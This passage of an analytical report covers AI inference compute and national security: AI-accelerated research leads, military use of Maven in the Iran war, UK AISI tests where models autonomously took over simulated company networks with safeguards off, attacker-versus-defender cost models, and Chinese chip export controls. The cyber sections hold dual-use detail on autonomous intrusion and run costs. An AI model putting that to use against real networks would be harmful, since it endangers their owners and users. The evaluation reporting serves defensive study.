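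In the simplest model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), higher research productivity makes progress faster but not self-amplifying, and a developer can cross into self-amplification before anyone notices an acceleration. For now, a larger inference fleet would probably give its owner faster progress but not a runaway lead.

### AI 2027's forecast and what has happened

The compute forecast published with AI 2027 in April 2025 can now be partly checked. It predicted that by the end of 2027 the leading developer would be able to run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human speed, using about 6 percent of its compute, and that experiments would need several times as much compute as the agents.

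With a year left, Anthropic's 30,000 agents fall far short of that, and most of them need a person to direct them. The forecast looks more accurate on how compute is divided. Anthropic's agents probably use a small part of its compute, while research, training and internal use accounted for at least 66 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes the leading developer's algorithmic progress twice as fast by around the end of 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to the first figure, though METR measured benchmark scores rather than algorithms. The scenario's next steps depend on AI systems that do most research without people, and Anthropic found no such work in its index.

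### How much capacity is a lead worth?

A developer that is ahead gets more out of each chip, so it can match a competitor that has more chips but older models. If the cost of a given result falls by a factor f each year, a lead of t years offsets a capacity gap of f^t. The table uses Gundlach and colleagues' estimates that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year overall, and by a factor of 3 from better models and software alone.

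| Yearly fall in cost | Gap that a three-month lead offsets | Lead needed to offset a threefold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 times | 12 months |
| 5 times | 1.5 times | 8 months |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 6 months |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Anthropic would have needed a lead of two to four months to make up for the difference. SpaceXAI had little more than a third of OpenAI's compute and would have needed a lead of five to eleven months.

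The threefold rate is probably the best guide for two developers with similar chips. Prices also fall because hardware gets cheaper and sellers compete, but neither gives the leader an advantage, since its rival can buy the same hardware. Prices also don't measure what a model costs its developer to run, since a developer with a large profit margin may have made its models far more efficient without lowering its prices.

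If research speeds up, each month of lead becomes more valuable. The table assumes that costs fall by a factor of 5 or 10 a year. If they fell 1.9 times as fast, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic, a three-month lead would offset a gap of 2.1 times at the lower rate and 3 times at the higher rate.

The calculation also assumes that both developers' models can do the task. If only one developer's model can, the other developer cannot make up the difference with more chips. On Epoch AI's set of unsolved conjectures, for example, GPT-6 Astra solved Problem 74 every time, while four other models failed on their only attempts and might have kept failing with more. This advantage can end abruptly if the competitor's next model can do the task even occasionally, because the competitor can then use its larger number of chips to make more attempts, provided that it can recognise a correct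 result.

### Keeping the best model in-house

A developer could try to preserve its lead by keeping its best model for its own research and selling access to an older one. Competitors could not use the new model for their own work or train on its answers. Developers try to learn from each other's products, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models. Keeping the new model in-house would also let the developer run research agents on chips that would otherwise have served that model to customers.

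Patel asked in August 2026 why Anthropic wouldn't keep its best model six months ahead of the one it sells. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a six-month head start is worth as much as having 2.2 to 3.2 times the capacity. But a developer that holds back its best model also gives up revenue, and Patel expects it to earn less per megawatt as competitors catch up with the model on sale, so it could afford fewer new chips. He estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 5 at the end, which makes a year of growth worth about as much as the six-month head start. A developer that fell behind in buying chips could therefore lose everything it had gained by holding back its model.

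Developers have held back models, but Patel attributes this mainly to safety and regulation. When he spoke, OpenAI had not released Astra, and he said it wasn't widely used inside the company either. If so, it gave OpenAI little advantage in research. OpenAI has since put Astra on sale.

Developers can also restrict what customers use a model for or how fast it runs for them. Patel complains that customers can't use Anthropic's Mythos to make inference more efficient, one of the improvements most useful to a competitor. He also thinks OpenAI keeps some of its fastest service for its own staff, because their work is worth more to the company than a customer's payment.

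How long a lead lasts also depends on how quickly competitors copy the discoveries behind it. Suppose a developer with twice its rival's compute makes progress 1.4 times as fast. If no discoveries leak, its lead grows by about five months every year. If the rival learns of each discovery within three months, the lead in methods never exceeds three months, and the larger developer's only other advantage is its chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that shared improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single developer is.

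Nobody has measured how long copying takes. Patel estimates that most leading Chinese developers have only 100 to 200 megawatts each, compared with several gigawatts for Anthropic, yet he thinks they are not that far behind, at least as far as the public can see. In May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 matched a model OpenAI had released nine months earlier on Epoch AI's index. In released models, a developer with more than ten times the compute has so far led such competitors by months.

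## When would a state most need inference capacity, and who could deny it?

Governments mostly get their AI models from companies that are already short of chips for customers and research. In a crisis, a government may have only days or hours to act, so it depends on capacity it already controls or that a supplier will provide immediately. How much it needs depends on whether it faces a few hard problems or very many easier ones.

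A government may need only a few long runs to analyse one piece of malicious software or look for weaknesses in one war plan. For these tasks it needs the best available model and experts who can judge its answers, but not many chips. The amount of inference it can run matters most when it has to check every important network in the country or read everything its intelligence agencies collect. The table roughly compares four situations.

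| Situation | Time available | Inference needed | Likely bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software flaws after a dangerous model appears | Hours to weeks | Small for one network, very large for a whole country | Access to the newest model, then staff to install fixes |
| Intelligence analysis in a crisis | Hours to days | Moderate for text | Chips approved for secret material, then analysts |
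| Military planning | Hours to weeks | Moderate | People to check the plans |
| Drones that run models on board | Seconds | Small for each drone, with no data centre involved | The number of drones with suitable chips |

Reading text takes little hardware. Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6 imply that one GB200 rack would need about 42 minutes to read a million 8,000-token reports and write a 1,000-token summary of each, far less time than analysts would need to read the summaries.

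### Military use in the war with Iran

The best figures on wartime use come from the US campaign against Iran in early 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, video and intelligence reports and helps identify targets. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days and that Maven's use peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day, 45 times its level before the surge.

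That is still a small amount of inference by commercial standards. OpenAI's API was handling 15 billion tokens a minute in late March, so it processed as many tokens in 80 seconds as Maven did on its busiest day. Maven averaged about 230,000 tokens a second that day. About 22 GB200 racks running Kimi K2.6 could produce that many, even if all of them were output tokens from requests with 128,000 tokens of input. A model that needed ten times the hardware would take 220 racks and about 33 megawatts. The token count may leave out some of the work of analysing images and video, and use was probably uneven over the day.

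The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, nevertheless said that his biggest fear was "can we keep up?" This may be because he wants more capacity at every level of classification, but secret material can only go on approved systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, approval for a new system can take up to 18 months. A government could therefore have plenty of chips in its territory and still run short on its secret networks.

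Ordinary budgets can also run out. *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (Hale, 2026) reports that soldiers used up their allowances faster than the Army expected. By September, more than 100,000 people were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). An agency that buys only enough capacity for normal use can't absorb a 45-fold increase in demand, since world capacity grows by only about 11 percent a month.

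More inference produces more suggested targets, but people still have to check them. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) cites a test in which 20 people using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. In Iran, planners selected over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Giving each target one hour of expert review would have required at least 125 people working eight-hour shifts.

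On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that US investigators had found the United States responsible. According to Breaking Defense, outdated intelligence reportedly caused the strike. More inference would have helped only if someone had used it to compare the old intelligence with newer images.

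Drones that run models on board don't depend on data centres during a flight. Späth describes Ukrainian drones with cameras and AI chips that can keep following a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. No cloud company can interrupt them, but their owner has to install the chips in each drone beforehand and can't add computing power in an emergency.

### How much inference do simulated cyberattacks take?

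Cyber defence offers better evidence on the value of extra inference, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far models get with different inference budgets. It builds simulated company networks and instructs a model to take control of them. Taking over The Last Ones, a network with weak defences, requires 32 steps that together would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zero Energy, which AISI finished later, has much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

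| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
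| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Larger token budgets helped models on The Last Ones, a test network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model's progress was still increasing with more tokens at the limit of 100 million per run. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

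AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the same pattern in a set of shorter exercises. Success rose with the logarithm of the token budget, as it often does in other tests. For about 8 percent of the tasks, models succeeded only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

The tokens needed also grow with the length of the task. AISI estimates that an agent needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens for a task that would take a human expert twice as long. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that frontier models could complete 80 percent of the time from about 2 hours of expert work to 14.

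On Zero Energy, the choice of model mattered more than token price. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run at 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, found a similar gap on real systems. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

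These tests were easier than a real attack in several ways. The earlier networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond. It was also small, ran entirely on the company's own premises and lacked one standard Windows protection. A mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards against harmful requests.

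Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the result as a rapid advance since April. AISI had expected the network to hold out much longer.

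### Does more inference favour attackers or defenders?

The software writer Drew Breunig argues that defenders must use more tokens looking for flaws in a system than attackers will use exploiting them (quoted in Willison 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*). He bases this on AISI's finding that Mythos Preview kept improving with more tokens. If he is right, the side with more inference has the advantage. But attackers also have an advantage because they need only one flaw that the defenders missed.

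A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a program has n flaws, and each run of a model has a probability p of finding any particular one. Defenders make d runs and fix everything they find, and attackers then make a runs. On average:

flaws found by attackers = n × (1 − p)^d × [1 − (1 − p)^a]

With 20 flaws, p = 1 percent and 100 runs on each side, the defenders miss about seven flaws, and the attackers find between four and five of those. Equal spending is far from enough. If the defenders make 500 runs and the attackers still make 100, the attackers find 0.08 flaws on average, so they will usually find none.

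Defenders of widely used software can afford this more easily than one might expect from the numbers. At $168 a run, 500 runs would cost $84,000, and the resulting fixes would protect every customer who installed them. The software's maker also has the source code and can start searching for flaws before release. Breunig's rule is harder to follow for organisations with unusual or neglected systems, because they bear the cost of checking those systems alone.

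The calculation also assumes that both sides have equally good models. More runs won't reveal a flaw that only the attackers' model can find, so defenders with fewer chips but earlier access to a better model may be safer than defenders with more chips and an older one.

When a government checks networks across a whole country, deadlines matter more than price. At the median cost, it would pay about $17 million for one run like GPT-6.2 Astra's against each of 100,000 networks.

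- To finish in a week, with ten runs one after another on each slot, it would need about 10,000 agents at once. At 300 agents per rack, they would fit on 33 racks. If each needed ten times as much hardware as an agent running Kimi K2.6, they would need about 330 racks and 50 megawatts.
- To finish in a day, it would need all 100,000 agents at once. On the same cautious assumption, they would take 3,300 racks and 500 megawatts, over a third of the power that Anthropic reportedly had at the end of 2025.

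An attacker who wants to break into one network needs only one of those slots. Starting a dozen runs at once would cost roughly $2,000, and the attacker could stop the rest once one succeeded.

Even with 500 megawatts to spare, a government would end up with only a list of flaws. Staff would then have to test and install fixes while keeping essential services running. Haigh advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours, disconnect old systems they can't protect, and prepare to isolate and restore systems after an attack. Much of this requires trained staff and preparation, but little or no inference. Engadget reports that some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services were down for days after an AI-powered hack.

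Extra inference capacity favours defenders who get the best model early and can install fixes quickly. When fixes take weeks, it favours attackers, who can use the same models to find flaws that defenders know about but haven't repaired.

### What did early access give defenders?

A developer can try to give defenders a head start by letting them use a dangerous model before the public can. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it generally. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity initiative, at the same time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May, reported that defenders had used recent models to make significant advances in finding flaws, but gave no count of the flaws they had found or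 fixed.

The head start may have been short. By the time AISI published those results, five weeks after the announcement, GPT-5.5 had already matched the earlier version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. But Epoch AI found that the April version of Mythos was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, so defenders who could use it kept some of their lead. They had weeks or months to find and fix flaws, which was enough time for a well-staffed software company but probably not for every hospital or local council that uses its products.

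OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra more widely but restricts what customers can do with it. OpenAI rates the model at its Critical level for cyber risk, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

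These restrictions can also hinder defenders, because looking for a flaw in one's own software can resemble looking for one in someone else's. The developer has to decide whom to trust with fewer restrictions. It trusted the British government enough to let AISI test both Astra models without their safeguards, and the NCSC used the results to warn British organisations. A government without such an arrangement would have to rely on other countries' warnings or on a weaker model.

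### Who can cut off access?

A developer can act fastest because it can close an account or change what its model will do without touching any hardware. Google was an early partner in Project Maven, the US military programme that produced the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts that the company withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its involvement in military AI. Palantir took over shortly afterwards.

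In a 2026 dispute over conditions of use, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully automated strikes or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon ended the partnership, according to Gungor (2026), in *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*. On this account, Anthropic did not switch Claude off. But a state with no other supplier would have had to accept Anthropic's conditions or do without.

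Accounts differ on which model mattered most in the war. The Washington Post reported in March that the Pentagon had used Claude with Maven while planning its attacks. In a sworn statement in June, Stanley credited a government version of xAI's Grok with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Both accounts could be true if Maven used more than one model. Stanley had reason to stress Grok's importance, because he was opposing the lawsuit over the gas turbines at xAI's Colossus 2 data centre.

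The Pentagon has since added OpenAI's and xAI's models to its general AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini. Having several suppliers protects it against losing any one of them, but switching models during a crisis would still take time for testing and retraining staff.

A cloud company can end a contract or stop supplying machines, even if the developer wants to continue. The 90 days' notice in SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic would give Anthropic's government customers some warning, but courts and power companies can interrupt a site sooner. In the Colossus 2 case, Stanley argued that a court should not let an environmental dispute disrupt a large data centre, calling such centres "as foundational to our modern defense posture as traditional munitions production".

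An enemy can deny a state inference capacity by attacking data centres. On 1 March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged another in Bahrain, according to press reports cited in *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026). The damage caused regional outages. A month later, Iran threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the UAE but did not carry out the threat. Clancy and Naugle point out that cheap long-range drones can threaten very expensive buildings.

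Providers can move many customers to other sites after such an attack, but they need spare chips there, and the law may forbid them to move secret or personal data abroad. A country that puts most of its capacity in one large data centre makes itself easier to cut off.

### What could the US government claim in an emergency?

The government of the country where the chips are located can also put its own needs first. The main American law for this purpose, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and require companies to fulfil defence contracts before others. Most of these powers expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

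Computing time plausibly counts as a service or the use of a facility, although the Act doesn't name it. A defence agency could put a priority rating on an order for 100 megawatts of inference. The cloud company would then generally have to serve that order before unrated ones, and the Act would protect the company from damages claims over the resulting delays. At Colossus 2, for example, a military order might displace some of Anthropic's capacity.

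To control how a scarce material is distributed across the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is essential to national defence and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market.

The Act gives the government a clearer claim to chips than to an unrestricted model. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can refuse a rated order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that its limits on autonomous weapons are part of those terms, or that a model without them is a different product. The government could dispute both points, and a court might not settle the matter before the crisis ended.

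A priority order only moves capacity from one customer to another, and the machines may not be approved for classified work. Foreign customers would be among the easiest to displace because they have little influence over the decision.

### What can states without large fleets do?

One reason for a state to have domestic inference capacity is that it cannot store tokens. Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions* that a country can keep oil or gas for an emergency, but a cut in its AI supply takes effect immediately. He sees good reasons to run some services at home, such as those that handle secret information, manage power grids or need very fast answers.

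Leicht doubts that a country should try to meet all of its inference needs with domestic data centres. Data centres cost more to build and run in many advanced economies than in the United States or the Gulf, so the government might have to subsidise their use or force customers to buy from them. The country would still have to import new chips and models regularly. He thinks it would gain only a little independence at a high price.

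This objection is weaker in a short crisis. Service stops the same day if a foreign company closes an account, whereas chips already in the country can keep working for years after a foreign government stops exports. Domestic capacity gives a state time to find another supplier if it also has a model that nobody can withdraw. A local data centre running a closed model may still depend on the developer's permission.

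Leicht also criticises middle powers' plans, which in 2025 were typically for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, as too small to bring much international influence, but these fleets would be quite large for emergency use. At 180 H100-equivalents per GB200 rack, 100,000 H100-equivalents would equal about 560 racks, more than the 330 needed to test 100,000 networks in a week on the cautious assumption above. The fleet would also have to be secure and available at short notice, and Leicht found few plans that included special security measures.

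A state that can't afford such a fleet can reserve capacity abroad. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that the United States should supply more computing power to its partners while keeping the most capable infrastructure under its own control. She points to an agreement that would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. She wants to strengthen American leadership, but acknowledges the risk to the partners. The United States showed that it was willing and able to limit access when it capped chip exports to most countries in January 2025, though it later withdrew the caps. A reservation protects the buyer against ordinary shortages and damage at home, but probably not against a host government that wants the chips itself.

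Neighbouring states can also share a facility. The European Union's EuroHPC programme gives researchers free time on supercomputers in several member countries, with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) doubt that EuroHPC and the planned AI Factories will close Europe's gap in AI compute. The American equivalent, NAIRR, offered the computing power of only about 5,000 H100s, or 28 GB200 racks.

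These programmes serve research, so users must apply for time, and companies that use EuroHPC must publish their results. A government could not use them for secret work in an emergency unless the rules changed. Also, if several members faced the same cyberattack, they would all need the facility at once.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a government that has done so can run it for as long as it has working chips. Späth regards these models as the main way for smaller states to obtain advanced AI, because they have usually caught up with the best closed models within months. He calls the resulting choice "managed dependency", in which a state chooses and diversifies its foreign suppliers instead of trying to do without them.

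A lag of a few months can still matter a great deal in cyber defence. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. If an open model were nine months behind the best closed one, as Kimi K2.6 was on Epoch AI's general index, it could complete tasks only about a quarter as long. The open model would still be useful for summarising reports, translating messages and keeping routine services running.

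| Insurance | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips with an open-weight model | Foreign companies and governments can't switch it off | The best closed models may be much more capable |
| Domestic chips with a closed foreign model | Service can survive the loss of foreign data centres | The developer may be able to withdraw the model |
| Reserved capacity abroad | An attack at home doesn't destroy it | The host government may take priority |
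| A facility shared with neighbours | Each state pays only part of the cost | Several members may need it at once |

For most smaller states, a small domestic fleet of chips running an open model looks like the best first purchase, because it would keep essential services running through any of the foreign cut-offs. Contracts with suppliers in two or more countries could provide access to better models. Universities and companies could use the domestic chips in normal times if their contracts let the government take them over within hours.

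## Do chip export controls limit China's inference capacity?

Since 2022, the United States has tried to limit China's supply of the best AI chips. Chinese companies still run models for hundreds of millions of people, using weaker Nvidia chips, Huawei's chips, smuggled chips and chips rented in other countries. The export controls reduce the computing power that China can buy, but they restrict chips mainly based on their usefulness for training, and some of the chips they allow are very good at inference.

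### How much computing power does China have?

Estimates of China's compute differ mainly because they measure different things. Lennart Heim's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) gives each country's share of total capacity. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts chips, using SemiAnalysis projections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates what Chinese companies own. A later Epoch AI study, summarised in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, tracks where new chips have gone since 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds rented and smuggled chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also includes rented chips in an October 2026 estimate reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).

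| Estimate | What it measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | Share of total computing capacity | 12% | 77% |
| CSIS, end of 2025 | Number of AI chips | 4.6 million | 14.3 million |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Share of computing power owned | Just over 5% | – |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Share of computing power that companies can use | About 12.5% | – |
| Epoch AI, 2022 to June 2026 | Share of newly supplied computing power | Under 10% | About 72% |
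| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | Computing power, including rented chips | 4.6 million H100-equivalents | – |

The two figures of 4.6 million match by coincidence. CSIS counts weak and strong chips equally. Of the 4.6 million chips it counts for China, 2.7 million are models that Nvidia weakened to comply with US rules, and Huawei made the other 1.9 million. According to Epoch AI's study of new supply, China has received 18 percent of the world's AI chips since 2022 but less than 10 percent of their computing power.

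Some estimates also include chips that others leave out. A chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia adds to what Chinese companies can use, but not to what they own. This distinction probably explains much of the difference between Epoch AI's 5 percent and ChinaTalk's 12.5 percent. CSIS leaves out smuggled and rented chips, and it assumed 2025 deliveries that the US government interrupted for part of the year.

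The national shares of computing capacity in RAND's article imply that the United States had 6.4 times China's capacity, although the article also gives a figure of roughly ten times. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives 16 times for all AI computing power. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, attributes that figure to the Institute for Progress and applies it only to training compute. This is more plausible, because if China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, 16 times as many would give the United States 74 million, while the whole world would have only about 60 million at the end of 2026 even if its stock tripled during the year. For total compute, an American advantage of six to ten times fits the estimates better.

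### Huawei and the shortage of memory

Many of Huawei's best chips contain parts made in Taiwan. According to RAND, TSMC broke the controls by making about 3 million chip dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through another Chinese company. Heim estimates that the resulting chips provide as much computing power as a million H100s.

Estimates of what Huawei can produce in 2026 vary widely. In a leaked transcript from May, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, tells investors that Huawei can make about 750,000 AI chips that year for all Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. Heim treats three of Huawei's 910C chips as equal to one Nvidia B200, which is 2.3 times as fast as an H100. By that measure, 750,000 910C chips would equal about 570,000 H100s. Wing's *China's Open-Weight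 Takeover*, an investor's analysis, puts the limit at 250,000 to 300,000 chips of this class, because China can't make enough high-bandwidth memory.

The United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory on 2 December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The plan had leaked in July, and Heim says Chinese companies stockpiled enough memory in the meantime for the next few years. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Since decode depends on memory bandwidth, the memory controls may limit inference more directly than the controls on processors.

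### Smuggled and rented chips

Chip smuggling is hard to measure, but trade records give some idea of its size. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route alone. US authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

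Renting chips provides more computing power and, until November 2026, appeared to be legal. ChinaTalk estimates that China rents the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s, which is about a fifth of its compute and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. These figures are still rough, since ChinaTalk estimated in April that rented chips were more than a third of the total. The Institute for Progress expects them to make up 24 percent of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31 percent a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

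Three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. American pressure on a few landlords could therefore affect a large part of China's supply.

### Why the H20 passed the test

The first controls, in October 2022, set limits on a chip's processing speed and on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Large training runs need both kinds of speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but were still good for inference, because inference depends less on fast connections between chips.

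In October 2023, the Commerce Department replaced connection speed with performance density as a test for export restrictions, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The new test restricted the H800, which the old one had allowed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a much slower processor than the H100 but more memory.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Total processing performance |
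|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 15,832 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | About a sixth of the H100's |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 15,832 |

US export controls measure chips mainly by total processing performance. This is a chip's peak calculation rate multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved, so memory doesn't affect it. The H200 can generate text considerably faster than the H100, but the two chips have the same score, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) shows.

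Somala's *Ban the H20* reports that the H20 produces up to 20 percent more tokens per second than the H100 when batches are small. When a provider serves many users at once or the inputs are long, processing speed becomes the limit, and the H20 is closer to a sixth as fast as the H100. A provider could reduce this problem by processing inputs on other chips and using H20s only to generate the answers.

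Counts in H100-equivalents can understate China's inference capacity because they compare chips by processor speed, not memory bandwidth. Somala cites an estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China. A million H20s equal about 170,000 H100s in processor speed but 1.2 million in memory bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If other chips have about the same ratio of speed to bandwidth as the H100, counting the H20s by bandwidth would roughly double that figure and raise China's share of the world total from 5 percent to nearly 10 percent.

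### US policy from the H20 to remote access

The United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again around the middle of the year, but Beijing then objected. In July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the chip. State media called the H20 unsafe, and the government barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips.

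In December 2025, President Trump approved the sale to China of Nvidia's H200, which is about six times as fast as the H20. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped to slow China's efforts to develop its own chips while still denying it the newer Blackwell chips. Each H200 had to pass through the United States for inspection, and the government charged a 25 percent duty. From January 2026, the Commerce Department reviewed applications case by case. It limited shipments to China to half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

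By May, the department had approved about ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. The companies had held back after guidance from the Chinese government. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that by November several companies had received that many, while another 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet allowed them into the mainland.

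If five companies received 10,000 chips each, the deliveries added about 1 percent to China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have added 13 percent, but that count may be too high. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these and similar chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. If the count is right, Nvidia must have sold most of the chips in other quarters. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why.

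The Commerce Department has announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives its effective date as 19 November. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives Chinese companies access to more compute than about 758 H100s provide. A data centre could offer four GB200 racks without reaching that limit. Based on Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6, those racks could run about 1,200 agents with long contexts.

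Earlier policy on rented chips focused on training. In May 2025, BIS advised suppliers to watch for data centres that train models for Chinese companies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The new rule's stated purpose is also to prevent training, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains, but its limit applies however the chips are used. Chinese companies that rent large numbers of chips only to serve customers will therefore lose access too, unless their suppliers get licences.

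The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, and it exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems. ByteDance, which recommends videos to an enormous number of people, could benefit greatly from a broad reading of that exemption. The department's legal authority is also uncertain. It had previously advised that selling computing time was not an export, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House has passed a bill on remote access, but according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Senate is still discussing tougher export legislation.

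ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule strictly, partly because the Treasury and the National Security Council had to direct the department to issue it. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026), Rhodium Group expects American policy to settle between bargaining with China and strict enforcement.

### Heim's distinction between one model and a whole economy

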